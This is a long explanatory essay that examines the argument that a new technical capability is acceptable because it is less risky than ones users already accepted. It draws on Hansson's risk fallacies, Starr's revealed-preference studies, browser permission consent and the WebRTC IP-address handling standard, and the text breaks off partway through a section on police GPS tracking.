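# Justifying a new capability by pointing to riskier ones that users already accepted

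## The argument and its premises

The accepted-risk argument defends a new capability, meaning something that software, a device or another party is newly able to do. The defender grants that the capability carries some danger, then points to a more dangerous one that people already accept. The argument appears in disputes about computer security, medical devices, drug policy and nuclear safety, and it seldom takes more than a sentence.

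Take a website that asks to control a USB device, say a label printer plugged into the visitor's computer. A critic objects that a stranger's web page has no business sending commands to hardware. The defender answers that people install programs all the time, and that an installed program can drive the printer, read the owner's files and keep running after the browser closes. Next to that, a page that can reach one printer looks tame. (Browser makers have quarrelled over exactly this capability.)

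Written out, with X for installed programs and Y for the website's access to the printer, the reasoning has four lines:

1. Users accepted X.
2. Y is less risky than X.
3. Whatever is less risky than something users accepted is acceptable.
4. So Y is acceptable.

The first three lines entail the fourth, so a critic must find fault with one of the three. Each needs a different kind of support. Line 1 needs historical evidence of what users did and what they thought they were agreeing to. Line 2 needs a measurement, or at least an estimate. Line 3 is a rule about what people ought to permit, so facts about installed programs cannot establish it. It also takes the argument from "accepted", which describes what people did, to "acceptable", which means that something should be allowed to go ahead.

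Defenders usually leave out line 3. When they say "People already install programs that can do far more," they state the first two lines and leave the listener to fill in the rest. People often drop premises in conversation, mostly without harm, but this premise is the one most open to dispute.

The rule sometimes appears in writing on human extinction. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes a view on which a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than existing risks. A more cautious version allows comparison only with natural risks that nobody can at present avoid, and stricter variants of both require the new risk to be very small compared with the old one. This leads to an "asteroid test", which an artificial extinction risk passes if it stays below roughly one in a billion per year. The paper questions why one risk, perhaps a distressingly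 high one, should justify taking another that is easy to avoid. Even the cautious version would not help the defender of the USB feature, because people can decline to install a program, so installed programs are not an unavoidable natural risk and could not serve as X.

### Risk, comparator and threat model

Line 2 contains the phrase "less risky", and there is more than one way to be less risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates five technical senses of the word, two of which are numbers that a defender could compare. One is the probability of an unwanted event. The other is its expected loss, the probability multiplied by some measure of severity:

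expected loss = probability × severity

This second sense entered risk analysis through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on nuclear reactors, and is now standard in many disciplines. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* illustrates it with 200 deep-sea divers who each face a 0.1% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2.

The two senses can rank the same pair of capabilities in opposite orders. Suppose X gives each user a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of losing $5,000, and Y gives each user a 1-in-100 chance per year of losing $20. The expected loss is 50 cents a year from X and 20 cents from Y, so Y is less risky by that measure. But a user is a hundred times more likely to lose money from Y, so Y is far riskier if risk means the chance of any loss. A critic can't check a defender's claim that Y is "safer" until the defender says which sense is meant.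 The same ambiguity affects the asteroid test. One in a billion per year is a very low probability, but for a population of eight billion it comes to eight expected deaths a year, not counting people not yet born.

Some philosophers think that even expected loss leaves out too much. In his talk *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) objects that this measure treats risks as free-standing objects, when in fact they are "taken, run, or imposed". He thinks it matters a great deal whether a person risks his own life or somebody else's to get rich. If he is right, two capabilities with the same expected loss may still differ in ways that affect whether to allow them.

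The comparator is the earlier, accepted capability that stands in the place of X. Defenders choose it, and the argument depends heavily on their choice. The website's access to a printer looks modest compared with what installed programs can do, but it looks like a large step up from an ordinary web page, which can display text and pictures but cannot touch the printer. Users accepted ordinary web pages too, and in far greater numbers. With that comparator, line 2 is false and the argument fails. The four lines don't specify which comparator to use.

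Estimating either side of the comparison in computer security requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they start with and what they are after. For example, disk encryption protects a laptop well against a thief who steals it switched off, but hardly at all against a colleague who has watched the owner type the password. Whether it is safe therefore depends on which of these two people the owner is worried about. Whether one capability is less risky than another also depends on the threat model. An installed program is dangerous when an attacker can persuade the user to download and run it, whereas a web page's access to a printer is dangerous when an attacker can bring the user to a page and get past whatever permission the browser asks for. A defender of the new capability who compares only what an attacker could do with each one leaves out how the attacker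 would get access, which is also part of the risk.

### The sheer size fallacy

Four years after the talk, Hansson (2004) published "Fallacies of Risk" in the *Journal of Risk Research*, a short catalogue of ten errors that he found common in public debate. The first of them is the accepted-risk argument in all but name. He called it the sheer size fallacy, and Curry, in *Fallacies of risk*, a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, reproduces his three lines:

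> X is accepted.
> Y is a smaller risk than X.
> Y should be accepted.

His examples are a chemical exposure that people "have to" accept because lightning is more dangerous, and a technology whose risks are smaller than that of a falling meteorite. He objects that nobody is choosing between the technology and the meteorite. Comparing risks can settle a decision only when the two things compared are alternatives in that decision, and in any case people accept a risk together with its benefits.

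Hansson's version has three lines instead of four because it leaves out the unstated premise. The mistake can be described either as a conclusion that does not follow from his three lines or, once the premise is added, as a valid argument with a faulty premise. The choice matters little, though the four-line version is more useful in a live argument because it gives the defender a specific sentence to defend. His first line is also looser than "users accepted X", since "accepted" in his examples includes risks that people never agreed to and put up with only because they have no choice, such as lightning.

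The same list includes a converse sheer size fallacy, which treats the rejection of X as a reason to reject anything riskier than X. A regulator who would ban a food colouring for making people's hair fall out can sensibly approve a chemotherapy drug that does the same and worse, because the drug treats cancer and the colouring only changes how sweets look. Critics of new capabilities are as prone to this fallacy as defenders are to the original. A critic who says "We refused a weaker feature last year, so we must refuse this one" is comparing only the size of the risks. Curry remarks that all ten of the fallacies can be reversed in this way, and she is clearly right about this pair at least.

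### Weaker readings of the comparison

A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose a recipe site asks to stop the screen from dimming while the visitor cooks, and somebody defends the request on the grounds that installed programs can do far worse. The reasoning is as poor as before, but the request is probably fine, since the likely harm is a flat battery. A critic who refutes the accepted-risk argument has not yet given a reason to refuse Y.

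Some people who make the comparison offer it as evidence rather than proof. If many people knowingly install programs that can control their printers, that is some indication of how they weigh convenience against danger, and the record of attacks through installed programs may help an analyst estimate what attackers would do with a web page's access. On this reading, line 3 is a tendency rather than a rule: something less risky than what users accepted is more likely to be acceptable than it would otherwise seem. This claim is much easier to believe but also much weaker, and how weak depends on how much those users knew and how closely Y resembles X.

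Others use the comparison to demand consistency. They argue that anyone who objects to Y should also object to X, and that not doing so is special pleading, which means claiming an exception to a general rule without justifying it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) discusses a common example. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that when an action might cause grave harm, the people who propose it should have to show that it is safe. Opponents reply, "I take risks crossing the road every day", and say that under this principle they should never leave the house.

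A critic facing this demand can object to crossing the road too, drop her objection to the new thing, or name a difference between them that matters. The paper names two differences. Pedestrians look before they cross, which reduces the risk. And one pedestrian's mistake does not kill the others (if anything, it teaches them to be careful), whereas the paper is concerned with harms that could spread through a whole society. This is the right sort of reply to the charge of inconsistency, though whether genetically modified crops pose such harms is a separate and much disputed question.

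The demand for consistency is often fair, and critics of new software features sometimes cannot name a relevant difference. Even then, the demand does not establish line 4, because someone who sees no relevant difference between the website's access to the printer and an installed program's may conclude either that the website's access is acceptable or that installing programs should be harder.

### Arguments that resemble it

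Several other arguments sound like this one in conversation and fail for other reasons, so a reply that works against one may miss another.

The accepted-risk argument differs from a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which answers a criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct. Suppose an engineer objects to USB access, but their own company's browser accepts extensions that can read every page a user opens. Replying "You are in no position to complain" is a *tu quoque*, and it would fail if someone who had done nothing similar raised the same objection. The accepted-risk argument would still apply, because it rests on what users accepted, regardless of who objects.

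The sunk cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something because of money or effort that can't be recovered, as in "We spent two years building the USB interface, so we can't drop it now." The accepted-risk argument also relies on the past, but on a past agreement rather than past money or effort. A slogan like "users gave up their privacy long ago" can sound like either, but it may be neither if the speaker means that attackers can already get everything Y would give them. That is a factual claim that may be true and should be checked.

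An appeal to worse problems dismisses a worry because there are bigger things to worry about. A writer for the national-security website Lawfare had grown tired of hearing one version after terrorist attacks, in which someone cites the number of people who slip and die in the bathtub and implies that fear of terrorism is childish. The journalist Justin Fox named this "The Bathtub Fallacy". The bigger problem in such an appeal need not be one that anybody accepted. It could be a famine, for example. The appeal's conclusion is also about how much attention something deserves. An accepted-risk argument would instead conclude that terrorism is acceptable because people accept baths and terrorism kills fewer people than baths do, but the people who cite bathtubs do not believe that terrorism is acceptable.

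The inference from a clean record is harder to separate from this argument because defenders often use it to support line 2. It holds that a risk must be small because nothing has gone wrong yet. The physicist Richard Feynman encountered it while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that officials who certified the shuttle for flight often took an earlier flight without failure as a reason to accept the same risk again, and that their criteria gradually grew less strict. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel May Urge Restructuring NASA Over ‘Russian Roulette’* quotes him more bluntly: "It was a risk, you got away with it". In this inference X and Y are the same risk on different days, so there is no smaller risk to compare with a larger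 one, and the only evidence is that the earlier flights survived.

A record without accidents can be very weak evidence that a risk is small. By Feynman's account, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The programme flew 24 times before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. If the engineers were right, the chance of completing those 24 flights without a loss was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. Both groups should therefore have expected a clean record, and that record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', although the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand.

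Sometimes a record looks clean only because nobody could have detected the harm. Hansson imagines three chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each. The first gives 0.5% of them a liver cancer that almost never occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Statisticians can detect the five extra cases, but no one can tell which of the about fifteen patients became ill because of the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. This also adds five cases, but chance alone commonly moves the total by nine or ten, so the increase can't be detected. Harm from software can go undetected too. An attacker who copies a file through a printer's USB connection leaves the original where it was, and the owner, who has noticed nothing, is counted among the users who had no problems.

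## What it takes for users to have accepted a risk

Someone defending a website's request to drive a label printer starts by claiming that users accepted installed programs. Critics tend not to challenge this, since nearly everyone who owns a computer has installed something on it. But people use "accepted" for at least three different situations, and we cannot tell which one applies from the fact that a program is on someone's computer.

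### Exposure, tolerance and consent

A person is exposed to a risk if it can harm them, whether or not they know about it. Suppose a shop installs a trial program on a laptop before selling it, and the buyer never opens the program. If the program has a flaw that lets attackers in, the buyer is exposed to that risk without having decided to take it.

Users can tolerate a risk only if they know about it. A freelancer may distrust a video-call program but install it anyway because her only client uses no other. She knows about the risk and dislikes it, but puts up with it to keep the client.

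Informed consent, as doctors and medical researchers use the term, requires even more. A person must agree freely, after someone has told them what they are agreeing to and they have understood it. The freelancer did not give informed consent if nobody told her what the program could do, and arguably also if refusing would have meant losing her income.

Exposure to a risk, tolerance of it, and consent to it each require different evidence. Defenders of a new capability usually have only a count of installations of the earlier one, which establishes only that users were exposed to its risk. To establish tolerance, they must also show that those users knew of the risk. To establish consent, they must show that the users understood the risk and could have said no.

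The gap matters because of the unstated rule in line 3, that anything less risky than something users accepted is acceptable. The rule has some appeal if "accepted" means "gave informed consent to", but it is absurd if "accepted" means "were exposed to", because an unnoticed password leak would then justify any smaller leak. If a defender proves line 1 in the sense of exposure but relies on line 3 in the sense of consent, the argument is invalid because "accepted" has changed meaning.

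### Starr and the evidence of behaviour

Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the most ambitious attempt to establish something like line 1 in a 1969 *Science* paper on how much technological risk the public would bear. He worked from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do rather than what they say.

Starr had to assume that national accident records show consistent patterns in how the public uses technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict future ones. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein identify a third assumption, that society has reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. If it has, the risk people now run from an activity is the risk they find acceptable, and accident statistics can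 substitute for consent.

He then estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit of several activities, and plotted one against the other. Two of his results became famous. The risk people accepted seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous. And for the same benefit, the public seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they were voluntary, as with skiing, than when they were involuntary, as with food preservatives.

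Starr also applied the method to a new technology. He estimated that conventional electricity caused four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and he used that figure as a benchmark for nuclear plants. His argument has nearly the same structure as the accepted-risk argument, with conventional power stations as X and nuclear ones as Y. However, Starr compared two technologies that supply the same product, which most defenders of software features do not do.

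Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his results depended heavily on how he had handled them. The cube rule came partly from mining, where Starr had compared accident rates with miners' wages. He had treated the whole wage as payment for danger, although miners would expect wages even in a safe pit. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for the ordinary work, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay, not with its cube.

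The factor of 1,000 had even weaker support. Starr based his curve for involuntary risks on four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and he placed the one for natural hazards arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. Using the other three, Otway and Cohen found that risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with the 1.8 power for voluntary activities. Curves with different powers cross, so no single ratio can describe the gap between them. If both curves were correct, doubling the benefit would change the ratio between involuntary and voluntary risk by a factor of 2^(6 − 1.8), or about 18.

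Otway and Cohen also distrusted their own curves, because with so few points, changing any one would change the line. One of those points was electricity, which Starr had valued at about $1,000 per person per year. Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another defensible method. They accepted that people probably care whether they can control or avoid a risk, but thought any estimate of how much they care was speculative.

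Another problem is that the list of involuntary risks includes driving. Someone who lives ten miles from work with no bus has little choice but to drive, yet they chose the car, the route and perhaps the house. Driving is better described as a tolerated risk, and a method that sorts risks only into voluntary and involuntary has no category for it.

Even if Starr's ratio had held up, it would have done the accepted-risk argument little good. Suppose people really do accept voluntary risks a thousand times larger than involuntary ones. Then showing that they chose to install programs would tell us very little about a smaller risk that reaches them without their choosing, because "smaller" would not be small enough. (Who starts an exposure also affects how large the risk is to begin with.)

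### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they asked people directly which risks were acceptable. Their 1978 study surveyed 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or members' husbands. Each participant rated either the benefits or the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, food colouring and nuclear power. All of them then judged whether each one's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The study defined a risk as acceptable if the added safety would not justify restricting or altering the activity.

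Half of the judgments were that the activity should be safer. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the study, reports that 40% of the judgments were that the present risk was acceptable and 10% were that more risk would be acceptable. These are shares of all the judgments, not of the 30 activities or of the participants. All 30 activities were part of ordinary American life, so if living with a risk meant accepting it, the share for "should be safer" ought to have been close to zero.

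Slovic and colleagues report that later surveys also found that people judged most current risks too high. They take this gap between perceived and desired risk as a sign that people are dissatisfied with the balance markets and regulators have struck. The surveys support Starr's claim that people will tolerate more risk from things they consider very beneficial. But voluntariness was only one influence on what people would accept, and familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to matter.

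The 50% figure is old, and the replication produced a different one. In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited Americans through an online labour market and, after excluding those who had not read the instructions, analysed 75 people's answers. They found that 25.8% of judgments were that an activity should be safer, and 66.4% were that its present risk was acceptable. The League of Women Voters group may have been unusually demanding, but Fox-Glassman and Weber think it more likely that many of the activities had become safer. They point out that American gun deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. Whatever the cause, the 1978 result is not a reliable description of people today.

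The later data contain an even better example of people doing something without accepting its risk. Participants who rated risks first thought, on average, that motor vehicles would have to be 7.9 times safer to be acceptable, while those who rated benefits first said 4.7 times. A sample of American adults must include many drivers, so these answers suggest that people drive even though they think the danger is several times too high.

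The participants also rated how voluntarily people take on each risk, from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). Skiing scored 1.57, motor vehicles 3.04, electric power 4.24 and nuclear power 5.08, with no obvious place to draw Starr's line. Another scale measured how well the people exposed to a risk know it, from 1 ("known precisely") to 7 ("not known"). Smoking scored 1.79 and food colouring 5.04, so the participants thought that smokers know the risk pretty well and that people who eat coloured sweets mostly do not. Both groups are large, but counting them would support quite different versions of line 1.

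### Why behaviour might still be better evidence

A defender of line 1 can answer that stating a preference commits a person to nothing. Somebody who tells a researcher that cars should be eight times safer does not have to pay for the safer car or drive at the lower speed limit. When the same person decided to drive to work this morning, they made an actual journey and saved time by it. Otway and Cohen have doubts about Starr's approach, but they grant that it has the advantage of dealing with decisions people made in the real world rather than in the artificial conditions of a laboratory.

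An article on the Cato Institute's website goes further, arguing that people can reach any level of injury risk they want by choosing among activities and goods. They can, for example, live in a house without stairs, pay someone else to shovel the snow, or take the train. They will keep doing a risky thing only until the expected harm from doing a little more would equal the benefit. On this view, a person's current level of risk is a considered choice, much like the amount they spend on food.

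Some of the survey answers are odd, which also helps the defender. Participants in 2013 gave handguns the highest risk rating of all 30 items and on average found that risk about right, while those who had started with risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. It is hard to believe that many people would hold both views after reflection. The groups had 33 and 42 participants, so a few extreme answers can move an average a long way, and the task was long and tiring. A regulator could reasonably give some weight to lift ticket sales, alongside these answers, when judging whether people accept the risk of skiing.

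But the Cato article's argument depends largely on an assumption it states, that people assess their risks accurately. As Otway and Cohen observe, accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was. If skiers believe that skiing is ten times safer than it is, their behaviour shows only that they accept the lower risk they imagine. The argument also requires that people have alternatives, and someone with no station nearby can't choose the train over a riskier way to travel.

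Behaviour is good evidence of consent when people know the danger and can leave without much trouble, and it becomes weaker evidence as either condition weakens. Someone who reads that a program has been copying its users' files, and keeps it even though a similar program is free, has shown something about what risks they will accept. But most people who install software have had no such warning. They know how the program helps them but not how it might harm them, so their use of it is good evidence that they value the benefit and hardly any evidence that they accept the risk.

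### The conditions for consent on the web

The Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for research on human subjects, divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. People must be fully informed of what they are agreeing to, understand it, be competent to decide, and be free from coercion. In *Reexamining Consent* (2018), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, applies these conditions to browser permission requests, such as whether a site may use the camera. Mozilla thinks consent is often a poor way to control access to powerful features.

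It is difficult to give users complete information about a risk because the people asking for permission may not have it. Microphone access, for example, can let two machines in the same room exchange ultrasonic messages that their owners cannot hear, and it may reveal how hard a computer is working from the noise of its fan. Researchers have also used battery readings to track people and motion sensors to recover passwords. Some of these attacks came to light only after outside researchers investigated. Users who clicked "Allow" before then could not have consented to those risks, since even the browser's engineers did not know about them.

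Even an accurate explanation may not make users aware of the risk. Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the project on which Google builds Chrome, gives the example of a site that asks for the fonts on a visitor's computer. The danger is that an unusual collection of fonts identifies the computer, so that sites can recognise it later, and nothing in a request about font files would lead an ordinary person to think of that. Chromium adds that people think about what they will be able to do if they say yes, not about technical capabilities, and that the request usually interrupts what they are doing.

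Chromium's research is more encouraging about notifications, location, camera and microphone. In interviews, people understood how a site could abuse each of these and often made rational decisions about them. The finding deserves some caution, because the guidance gives no figures for it and Chromium is reporting on its own product. It does fit common sense, since most people understand what a stranger could do with access to their camera.

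Acceptance can be involuntary even when nobody threatens the user. Some sites tell visitors to click "Allow" to prove that they are not robots. Others ask for a permission as soon as the page opens, before visitors have any idea why the site wants it. Some users refusing a request is one sign that people feel free to refuse. Chromium treats it as a good sign when some users reasonably decline a request that others allow, and Mozilla reports that people agree to share their location far less often than they agree to other requests. Mozilla partly blames sites that ask too early, and it may be right, but the refusals still suggest that the people who agreed were making a choice.

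Mozilla adds a fourth condition, accountability, to the three Belmont conditions. The user must be able to see what a site does with its access and to withdraw that access effectively. This matters because a browser often stores the user's permission and never prompts again. Olejnik points out in *Websites Ask for Permissions and Attack Forgiveness* that attackers who break into a site, as they did at British Airways and Ticketmaster, could use any permissions its visitors had granted to switch on cameras or send false news through notifications. In 2019 he knew of no case of attackers misusing permissions this way. But a reader who grants a permission to a newspaper's site has not consented to let someone who later takes over the site use it, even though the browser treats it as the same permission.

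Installed programs, the defender's example of a risk users already accepted, do badly by these standards. A person who installs a label-maker knows that it will print labels, but few installers mention that the program could also open the owner's tax return. Desktop computers seldom let the owner refuse that access and still use the program. "Users accepted installed programs" is therefore true if it means that users were exposed to the risk. It is probably true of many people if it means that they tolerated the risk, and of rather few if it means that they gave informed consent.

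### Camera consent and network addresses

The standard for internet calls provides a case in which line 1 is true in the strong sense, so we can use it to see how much that strengthens the argument.

WebRTC is the part of a browser that carries voice and video calls. It tries to connect the callers' computers directly, so each browser needs network addresses at which it might reach the other. Each browser collects its own computer's addresses and gives them to the website, which passes them to the other caller. The browsers then test pairs of addresses and keep the pair that works best. A website that uses WebRTC can therefore obtain more than the public address an ordinary website receives with a visitor's request, and the extra information can identify or locate people.

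The most serious leak concerns virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN sends a user's traffic through somebody else's server, so websites see that server's address instead of the user's. Some VPNs send only part of the traffic this way. In *WebRTC IP Address Handling Requirements*, Uberti and Shieh (2021) write that WebRTC can then discover both the VPN's address and the one assigned by the user's internet provider. The VPN therefore fails users who bought it to hide their location.

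WebRTC can also reveal the private address that a home or office router gives each device. This is often harmless, because millions of devices share a common address such as 192.168.0.2. But in the worst case, a private address never changes and carries 24 bits of identifying information, enough to distinguish nearly 17 million devices. A site could also use the address to link a normal window and a private window to the same device. If a user browses through a proxy, a server that fetches pages on their behalf, WebRTC may bypass it and expose the user's public address.

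An early draft of the standard justified the most revealing kind of address collection by comparing it with access the user had already granted. Hardie (2016) quotes the passage in *IP handling text*, a message to the mailing list of the working group writing the standard. According to the draft, WebRTC already asked for permission to use the camera and microphone, whose output is "typically much more sensitive" than address information. If the user had agreed to that, the draft argued, the browser should also be free to gather every address it could find and choose the best route for the call.

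This is the accepted-risk argument in a standards document, with the camera and microphone as X and the addresses as Y. Line 1 is unusually strong here because the defender can point to permission this user just gave this site, rather than to what people in general have done with other software. According to Chromium's interviews, the camera and microphone are also among the few capabilities whose abuse people understand.

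The argument still fails for someone like the person with the VPN. A woman who has moved to get away from a violent former partner might join a video support group, content for the group to see her face and hear her voice. Her IP address is the one thing she is hiding, and the browser gives it to the website, which may pass it to the other callers. For her, line 2 is false. The draft says "typically", which allows for such people, but its rule treats them like everyone else. Even users who would rank the two risks as the draft does have agreed only to the use of the camera.

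### The replacement text and the final rule

In April 2016 Hardie forwarded replacement text from Justin Uberti of Google, who co-wrote the standard. The new text dropped the comparison of sensitivity. Under it, browsers should gather all possible addresses only with the user's consent, because this would stop the usual "drive-by enumeration attacks", in which a page collects the addresses of anyone who opens it. Browser makers could decide how to obtain consent, for example by relying on the user's agreement to camera and microphone access.

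The proposal gave three reasons for that suggestion. The user had already consented to something. A person who turns on a camera generally wants a conversation, which works best with the best network path. Asking about addresses explicitly was "troublesome" because the underlying issue was complex and hard to explain.

The finished standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2021 as RFC 8828, defines four modes:

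| Mode | What the browser does | Effect on calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries every network connection the computer has, and so reveals the most addresses | Finds the best route |
| 2 | Keeps to the route that web traffic normally takes, but reveals the private address that goes with it | Direct connections still work |
| 3 | Does the same as Mode 2 but withholds the private address | Some calls take a detour, use a relay server or fail |
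| 4 | Does the same as Mode 3 and also sends calls through the user's proxy, if web traffic uses one | Quality often suffers |

Without the user's consent, a browser must not use Mode 1 and should use Mode 2. This is firmer than the 2016 wording, under which browsers only "should" wait for consent. Browser makers may also choose a stricter mode. The standard still leaves the form of consent to them and offers camera and microphone permission as one way to get it. Neither the comparison of sensitivity nor the remark about how hard the issue is to explain appears next to the rule. Uberti and Shieh defend the defaults there as a reasonable trade-off that lets trusted applications perform well and gives others only what they need for a direct connection.

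Mode 2 does not depend on consent. A page that never asks for the camera can still learn a visitor's private address. The defence is that direct connections are useful and that Uberti and Shieh knew of no way to have them by default while hiding the address. This defence weighs the benefit of direct connections against the loss of privacy, and people can dispute it on those terms. Another passage in the document faintly resembles the older style of argument, noting that Adobe's Flash Player had offered similar functionality since 2008. Uberti and Shieh draw no conclusion from this, and it does not show whether Flash users knew about it.

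The suggestion about camera permission drew an objection before publication. In March 2018, when the working group asked for last comments, Uberti stressed that it was only an example, not a requirement of the standard. Farrell (2018), in *WGLC for draft-ietf-rtcweb-ip-handling*, replied that if browsers in fact did this, the example was a requirement in practice. Uberti believed that the Brave browser used Mode 4 in its private windows. Farrell was pleased to hear it, but he assumed that the vast majority of browsers would use Mode 1 for the vast majority of calls, and he called the arrangement "a bit of a fig leaf". He said he had not surveyed the browsers, but his point about the text does not depend on a survey. If a rule requires consent but lets each browser maker decide what counts as consent, a browser can comply without asking anyone about addresses.

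Mozilla's paper on consent objected to the same arrangement as an example of what it calls permission bundling. Mozilla believed the working group had reasoned that the extra damage to privacy was negligible. It replied that bundling violates people's expectations, because a site gains abilities with no visible connection to the question the user answered.

### Whether the new reasons repair the argument

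The best reason Hardie forwarded is that a caller wants a good connection. It is the best because it links the addresses to the user's purpose in turning on the camera, instead of comparing risks. We can often presume that a person who wants something also wants the ordinary means to it, just as a patient who agrees to a blood test agrees to the needle.

How far this goes depends on what Mode 1 adds to Mode 2, which already allows direct calls. Mode 1 improves on it mainly for computers with more than one way onto the internet, because only then is there another route to find. One example is a laptop with both Wi-Fi and a mobile connection, whose owner may well want the better route. Another is a laptop with a VPN that leaves some traffic outside the tunnel. So the people whose calls could improve include those with the most to lose, and the presumption that a caller wants the best route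 is weakest for them. It can still be right for some VPN users, since Uberti and Shieh point out that people on a company VPN may prefer their calls to go outside it.

The user having already given some consent is a weaker reason. Read charitably, it treats permission to use the camera as evidence that the user trusts the site. This fits the milder version of the accepted-risk argument, which offers a comparison as evidence, not proof. That evidence counts for something, and requiring camera permission also excludes pages that never ask for it, which is an improvement over letting every site collect everything. But trusting a site to carry a conversation is different from trusting the site and everyone on the call with the user's location.

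If people cannot understand what the addresses reveal, agreeing to camera access cannot have been informed consent to revealing them, and the bundle fails the Belmont conditions of information and comprehension. According to Chromium's guidance, when a capability or its risks are very hard to explain, a permission may be the wrong safeguard, and designers should look for another way to reduce the danger.

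There is a respectable argument on Uberti's side for deciding on the user's behalf. A box asking whether a site may "enumerate all network interfaces" would baffle nearly everyone, and most people would click whatever made the call start. Their clicks would be recorded as consent, though they hadn't understood the question. Somebody has to choose a default, and engineers who understand the trade-off may choose better than a hurried caller. But a decision made on users' behalf has to be justified by their interests, including those of the woman in the support group, and claiming that she agreed does not help justify it.

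The choice of question is also part of the difficulty. Chromium recommends asking people questions they can answer about what they want to do. Few callers could say whether a site should see all their network interfaces, but somebody who pays for a VPN to hide their location can say whether their calls should stay inside it. The standard allows for this choice by letting a browser use a stricter mode for a user who wants all calls to follow the normal route.

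## How rate, population and initiator change a risk

Suppose the defender of the USB feature has good evidence for line 1, and the dispute moves to line 2, the claim that a website's access to a printer is less risky than an installed program. This is probably true of a single use, which is what people who say it usually have in mind, because one malicious program can do more damage than one malicious page that controls a printer. But a browser maker that adds the feature is deciding about every request that any site will send to any visitor. That decision depends on the total harm and who bears it, and a capability that is much safer per use can still do more harm in total.

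### A formula for total harm

A rough estimate of the total multiplies five quantities:

H = N × r × h × s × L

The expected harm in a year is H = N × r × h × s × L. N is the number of people exposed, and r is the number of requests each of them receives in that year. (For programs, a request means an installation.) Attackers send a share h of those requests, a share s of the hostile requests succeeds, and the victim loses L on average each time one does. The product h × s × L is the expected loss per use. People who defend a new capability by pointing to riskier ones tend to compare only this product and leave out N × r, the number of uses.

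The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the two comparisons can come apart.

| | Installed programs | Website prompts |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed (N) | 1 million | 100 million |
| Requests per person per year (r) | 2 | 20 |
| Share that are hostile (h) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of hostile requests that succeed (s) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Loss per success (L) | $1,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss per use | $0.50 | $0.002 |
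| Expected loss per person per year | $1.00 | $0.04 |
| Total expected harm per year (H) | $1 million | $4 million |

On average, a website prompt causes 1/250 as much harm per use as an installation. But people see prompts 1,000 times as often, 2 billion times a year compared with 2 million, so prompts cause four times as much harm in total.

Installed programs cost 1,000 people $1,000 each, while prompts cost 40,000 people $100 each. The dollar totals don't capture how badly each loss affects a person, since someone who can easily absorb a $100 loss may be unable to pay rent after losing $1,000. Still, installed programs would do more harm overall only if the larger loss were more than forty times as bad as the smaller one.

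A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on guesses. If attackers sent one prompt in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the total for prompts would fall to $400,000, less than the total for installed programs. Nobody can measure h for a feature that browsers have not yet released, so the arithmetic cannot establish that website prompts are the greater danger. It does show that line 2, read as a claim about total harm, needs estimates of N and r, which comparing single uses does not provide.

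### Harm per person

The defender can use the same table to make a better reply. Each person exposed to prompts loses an average of 4 cents a year, compared with a dollar for each person who installs programs. The total for prompts is higher only because a hundred times as many people receive them, and the total benefit grows with the number of people too. If a hundred million people each got a dollar's worth of convenience for 4 cents of risk, their number would be an odd reason to refuse them the feature.

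This reply is right as far as it goes, and a critic who only cites a large total has not shown much. But it rests on the assumption that the people who bear the risk are the people who benefit. Suppose only 2 million of the hundred million own a device they would ever want a website to control. The expected loss is then $2 a year for each person who benefits, twice the figure for installed programs. If everyone is equally likely to fall for a hostile prompt, people who get nothing from the feature bear 98% of the loss. The mismatch is much smaller for label-making software, because hardly anyone installs it without wanting to print labels.

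The figure per person also rises with the number of requests. At 500 prompts a year, or between one and two a day, it would reach the dollar that installed programs cost.

### Rate and the cost of following a car

American police have long been free to follow a car along a public road. In the 1980s they also used "beepers", radio transmitters that helped officers keep up with a vehicle, and the Supreme Court held that drivers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their public movements. When satellite tracking arrived, it was easy to defend in the same way. People already accepted that an officer might follow them, and a GPS device fixed to a car reveals only where the car goes. An officer following the car would see that too, and could also see who is driving and whom they meet. For any one journey, the device is no more intrusive than the officer and arguably less so.

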